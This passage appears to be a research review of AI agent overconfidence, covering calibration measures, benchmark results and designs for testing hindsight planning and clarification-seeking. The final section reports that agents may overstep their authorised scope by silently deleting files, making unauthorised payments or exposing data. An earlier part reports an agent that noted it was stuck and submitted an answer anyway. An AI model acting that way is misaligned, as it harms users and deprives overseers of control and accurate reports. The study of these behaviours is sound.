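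Now suppose a completed task earns 1, a failed one loses 1, and the agent attempts every task that it rates above 0.5.

| Estimates | Overconfidence | AUROC | Total earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| As given | 0.36 | 0.67 | −1 |
| Each lowered by 0.36 | 0 | 0.67 | +1 |
| 0.4 for every task | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

Lowering every estimate by the same amount corrects the average without changing their order. The agent then attempts only the task it had rated at 0.9. The estimates in the last row are right on average, but the agent can't use them to choose between tasks.

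Overestimates and underestimates can cancel out in an average, so researchers also use the expected calibration error. They group tasks with similar estimates, measure the gap between estimate and success rate in each group, and average the sizes of the gaps. Another measure, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between the estimate and the outcome, counted as 1 for success and 0 for failure. Its expected value is lowest when the estimate equals the true probability, so developers can use it as a training signal. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) notes that earlier training of this kind targeted single answers, not an agent's eventual success in a long task.

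### Estimates before, during and after a coding task

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software problems whose solutions change 107 lines of code on average. For each task, a separate agent built on the same model estimated the probability of success. Before the attempt, it could read the code but not run or change it. During the attempt, it saw the work so far. Afterwards, it reviewed the finished patch (the proposed change to the code).

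| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate before starting | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| After 25% of the steps | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| After 50% | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| After 75% | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| After reviewing the patch | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| After looking for bugs in the patch | 61% | 62% | 47% |

Gemini 3 Pro solved 22% of the 100 tasks but, after reviewing the patches, estimated a success rate of 77%. The standard error of the actual success rate is about 4 percentage points, so chance can't explain the 55-point gap. The gap was 77 points for the estimate made before starting, which is closer to what a planner calculates.

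The estimates were also poor at separating successes from failures, with an AUROC between 0.51 and 0.58 after a normal review. For all three models, the AUROC was slightly higher before the attempt, when less information was available, but none of these differences was statistically significant. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts the reviewer from the difficulty of the task. In one case, the agent estimated a 45% chance of success before the attempt because it might not know the exact name of a browser setting without an outside reference. The reviewer saw a sensible-looking patch and estimated 82%, but the patch failed.

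The models' average estimates of their chance of success fell during the work, but this isn't good evidence that they became more realistic, because the estimates fell about as much on tasks the models went on to solve as on tasks they failed. Claude Opus 4.5's estimates fell by 46 points on the tasks it solved and by 38 on the ones it failed. A supervisor who stopped runs when confidence dropped would have stopped many that were going to succeed.

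Asking the reviewer to look for bugs before giving an estimate reduced overconfidence by 13 to 15 points. In one example, a normal reviewer gave a one-line fix an 85% chance of success. The bug-hunting reviewer found that another part of the program would still leave out the new field and gave the fix 25%, and the patch did fail. For GPT-5.2-Codex, however, the instruction lowered estimates about equally for good and bad patches, like the constant subtraction in the example above. The other two models lowered their estimates more for bad patches, but the sample is too small to rule out chance. Looking for bugs raised the cost per task from $0.23 to $0.52 and still left all three models overconfident by at least 20 points.

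Asking another model to predict the outcome before the attempt would have helped little. All three models made the same prediction, success or failure, on 87% of the tasks, and only 13% of these shared predictions were correct.

More recent models also overestimate their success. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to estimate their chance of success from the task description alone, using two sets of command-line tasks. On the easier set, the gap between predicted and actual success ranged from 13 percentage points for GLM-5.2 to 38 for the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B. On the harder set, the models lowered their estimates by less than their success rates fell, so the gaps grew to 15 and 41 points.

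### Whether confidence affects what an agent attempts

In the first of three experiments in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to estimate their chances of success on 1,140 short Python tasks. Every model from the Llama, GPT and Claude families overestimated its success rate, though most were better than chance at distinguishing tasks they would solve from tasks they would fail. Only the Claude family became less overconfident as its models became more capable. An inflated estimate matters most if the agent acts on it, and the second experiment tested whether models do.

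In the second experiment, each model received nine offers of work, one at a time, with earlier offers and results still in view. A correct program earned $1 and an incorrect one lost $1. The researchers chose the tasks so that the model could solve half of them, so accepting every offer would earn $0 on average, the same as declining every offer. Accepting only the tasks it could solve would earn the model an average of $0.50 per offer.

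By the fifth offer, Claude Sonnet 3.5 had learned to accept only about half the time, and its profit rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed how often it accepted, and its profit stayed near 0. All the models remained overconfident, even though they had evidence that they could not complete about half of the tasks.

Sonnet 3.5 earned more although its stated confidence fell only a little. Barkan and colleagues explain this with a decision threshold. If w is the model's profit so far, u(w) is the value it places on that profit, and p is the estimate at which it is indifferent between accepting and declining, then

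p × u(w + 1) + (1 − p) × u(w − 1) = u(w).

For a risk-neutral agent, the threshold p is 0.5. The models were risk-averse, which implies a higher threshold. In the five-task example, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.85 has the same effect as lowering every estimate by 0.36. Either change helps only if the agent has some ability to tell likely successes from likely failures, because declining offers at random would leave the average profit at 0.

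A threshold rule predicted nearly all of the models' decisions, so Barkan and colleagues attribute the poor choices to inflated estimates rather than irrational decisions. The evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because each model stated its estimate and then its decision in the same reply, and may have made the decision fit the estimate. A test in which some models decide without first stating an estimate would show whether asking for one changes their choices.

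### When estimates become useful in a long task

In their third experiment, Barkan and colleagues gave ten models 499 software tasks and asked them to estimate their chance of success after every tool call, such as running a command. Only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident as it worked. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident, whereas the Claude model in Kaddour's study became less confident. The two studies used different tasks and mostly different models, which could explain the difference. It could also come from who made the estimate, since the working agent rated itself in Barkan's study, while a separate agent read the partial record in Kaddour's.

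*Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested five models as web-search agents on three sets of hard questions. The agents' stated confidence at the end of a run had an average AUROC of 0.85, far better than in Kaddour's coding tasks. Halfway through a run, none of the measures tested exceeded 0.60, and even at 90% of the run none reached 0.70.

Li and colleagues trace this to changes of direction. On one set of questions, the agent abandoned its line of search at least once in 87% of runs, with an average of 8.5 changes per run. Confidence in a line of search is a poor predictor of success if the agent later drops it. They recommend using the agent's confidence at the end of a run to decide whether to restart, which worked better in their experiments than intervening midway. Waiting until the end suits a search that the agent can repeat, but is too late if the agent has already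 sent a payment or deleted a file.

### Making an agent check its assumptions

None of these studies varied what the agent could find out. Fang and Ke (2025), in *Information Seeking for Robust Decision Making under Partial Observability*, did so with a benchmark in which each task has an ordinary version and at least one where something the agent would normally take for granted is false or unknown. Their planner, InfoSeeker, prompts a language model to work in a cycle:

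1. Propose actions that would test its assumptions about the task.
2. Carry them out and summarise what they reveal.
3. Plan the task with that information and carry out the plan.
4. Repeat until the task succeeds or the agent has used 100 steps.

For example, when a robot's controls are reversed, InfoSeeker tries all four directions, notes where each one leads and then plans a route. The table compares InfoSeeker's success rate with that of the best of four other planning setups.

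| Altered task | InfoSeeker, Gemini 2.0 Flash | Best other planner | InfoSeeker, GPT-4o | Best other planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm with a constant error | 80% | 6% | 22% | 12% |
| Navigation with reversed controls | 46% | 18% | 44% | 8% |
| Mixing paint in a dirty container | 80% | 60% | 78% | 76% |
| Mixing paint from mislabelled tubes | 14% | 6% | 36% | 10% |
| Building one stack, contents of inventory unknown | 62% | 22% | 34% | 20% |
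| Building several stacks, contents of inventory unknown | 34% | 36% | 26% | 50% |

The paper's headline gain of 74 percentage points matches the first row with Gemini 2.0 Flash. With GPT-4o, the gain in that row was 10 points, and InfoSeeker did worse than the best alternative when it had to build several stacks.

Telling the other planners about the uncertainty hardly helped. On the single-stack task with the unknown inventory, the best of them reached 28%. InfoSeeker's advantage therefore seems to come from its separate step for gathering information, which resembles the rule that forced Kiesel's search robot to look before acting on a guess. The result shows that checking was worthwhile, but not why the other planners failed to check. They may have overrated their plans, or they may never have considered that "left" could move the robot right. Asking each planner to estimate its chance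 of success in both versions would help distinguish these explanations.

### Asking for information that only a person has

Sometimes the agent can't discover a missing fact by acting and has to ask for it. For *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) took 300 database and software tasks and removed or obscured three to five pieces of information in each. One task asks for a count of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". Another language model plays the human and supplies a missing fact only when a question targets it. The researchers kept only tasks that reference models could solve at most 5% of the time without asking.

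| Model and type of task | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Missing facts obtained | Questions that were relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, database | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, database | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.4, database | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, database | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |
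| Claude Opus 4.6, software | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, software | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.4, software | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, software | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% |

A task counts as solved if any of three attempts succeeds. Small gaps in what the agent asks for greatly reduce its success rate because it needs every missing fact. If an agent has an independent 61% chance of obtaining each of four facts, it has a 14% chance of getting all four in one attempt and a 36% chance of doing so at least once in three attempts.

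Trinh and colleagues combine the last two columns, recall R and precision P, into a single score, 2PR/(P + R), which penalises agents that ask about everything. An agent that asks 50 questions to cover four of five missing facts has 80% recall but only 8% precision, so it scores 14.5%.

The reasons for not asking differed between models. The GPT models rarely noticed that anything was missing, while Claude Opus 4.6 often did. In 45% of one class of its failures, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway. That doesn't look like overestimating its chances of success, but a test that recorded only the lack of a question wouldn't distinguish it from failing to notice the gap. Timing also matters, because many gaps become visible only during the work. When Claude Opus 4.6 had only the task description and couldn't explore the database, the share of missing facts it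 obtained fell from 61% to 11%.

These were leading models in April 2026, and newer ones may do better. But a model that is good at a task won't necessarily ask good questions about it. *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026) found that models with extended reasoning wrote better code when requirements were complete but didn't ask substantially better questions when they were ambiguous. GPT-5 scored only 0.21 and 0.26 on the benchmark's two measures of clarification.

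Training can improve the questions models ask. Trinh and colleagues gave a 32-billion-parameter model a reward of 0.3 for each relevant question and −0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, plus a bonus for the share of missing facts it found. Without the bonus, a question increases the expected reward if it has more than a 25% chance of being relevant. After training, the model asked better questions and solved more tasks, and training on database tasks also improved its questions on software tasks.

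In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) reward a question by how much the reply raises the log-probability of the correct answer. If a reply raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.8, the log-probability rises by log 4, or about 1.39. A separate bonus teaches the model when to ask. With prompting alone, their models either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to help. A model trained in *Asking What Matters* (2026) matched GPT-5's performance with an average of 3.0 questions per task instead of 5.1.

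Asking for approval differs from asking for a fact, because the person has to judge a proposed action. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which users who face repeated requests stop paying close attention to what they approve. The simulated human in HiL-Bench never gets tired, so the benchmark's scores don't measure how an agent's questions would affect a real overseer.

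### Telling hindsight apart from other causes

Overconfidence alone doesn't show that a language model plans with hindsight. The model may be poor at estimating its own abilities. Training may have taught it to sound certain, as when a student model copies a teacher that can see the solution. Choosing the plan with the highest estimate can also inflate the model's forecast when the estimates are noisy, an effect called the optimizer's curse. And if a benchmark's tests reject correct programs, an agent that accurately predicts it will write one will appear overconfident.

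Dixon (2026), in *Model Validation of Agentic AI Systems*, proposes checking an agent's beliefs, forecasts and actions separately, because an agent can forecast well and still choose badly, or act on a poor belief and still get a good result. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) uses separate labels for whether a run succeeded and whether the task left something out. With both labels, a tester can distinguish an agent that doubts its skill from one that has noticed a missing fact.

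A test for hindsight needs two tasks with the same achievable value but different hindsight estimates. Suppose a reviewer will accept only one of two formats, and a hidden coin toss decides which. The agent can easily produce either format. In one version, it must submit immediately. In the other, it first saves a backup copy, which reveals nothing about the coin, and then chooses a format. The probability of acceptance is 0.5 in both versions.

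An agent that is generally overconfident by 0.2 would estimate 0.7 both times. An agent that plans like QMDP would estimate 0.5 when it must submit immediately and 1 when it saves a copy first. The difference between the two estimates is the evidence for hindsight. The coin fixes the true probability, so the tester doesn't have to estimate it from a few runs.

Because a stated probability may not guide what the agent does, the tester should also offer a choice. Suppose the agent can take a guaranteed reward of 0.8 instead of saving a copy and submitting for a possible reward of 1. The generally overconfident agent takes the 0.8, while the agent with hindsight turns it down and earns 0.3 less on average.

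A tester can distinguish QMDP from an optimal agent by making the reviewer's answer less reliable. If the answer is right 60% of the time and asking carries a penalty of 0.2, asking is worth 0.4, less than guessing, so an optimal agent would guess. QMDP still values asking at 0.8, so it asks. Changing only the penalty wouldn't distinguish them, because both ask whenever it is below 0.5 if the answer is reliable and the agent can't pause. Adding a free pause gives another test, because QMDP would then never accept a penalty to ask.

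| Change to the test | Planning with hindsight | General overconfidence | Noisy selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a step that reveals nothing before the choice | Estimate rises | Estimate stays the same | Estimate stays the same |
| Make answers less reliable | Asks as often | Asks less often | Asks less often |
| Assign the first action at random | Overestimate remains | Overestimate remains | Overestimate disappears |

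These predictions describe pure cases, and a real agent may combine several. A model might recognise an obvious coin-toss puzzle and answer it correctly without planning that way elsewhere, so the tester should build many matched pairs into ordinary work. The tester must also state in the instructions that nobody will volunteer the reviewer's preference, because otherwise a higher estimate after an extra step could be reasonable. Even a clear positive result would show only that the agent's estimates and choices follow the hindsight pattern, not that the model computes a hindsight value internally.

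Reports of agents exceeding the scope people have authorised don't, on their own, show that over-optimism was the cause. Mitchell and colleagues warn that agents may silently delete files, make unauthorised payments or expose private data, but in listing these harms they don't attribute any to over-optimistic planning. An agent might overstep because it wrongly expects approval, but it might also misunderstand its limits, or expect an objection and go ahead because its training rewarded finishing the task. Investigators can't tell which of these happened from a record of the action alone. To show that over-optimism was the cause, they would need evidence of what the agent expected beforehand, and would have to show that it stays within its limits when they rerun the task with that expectation corrected.
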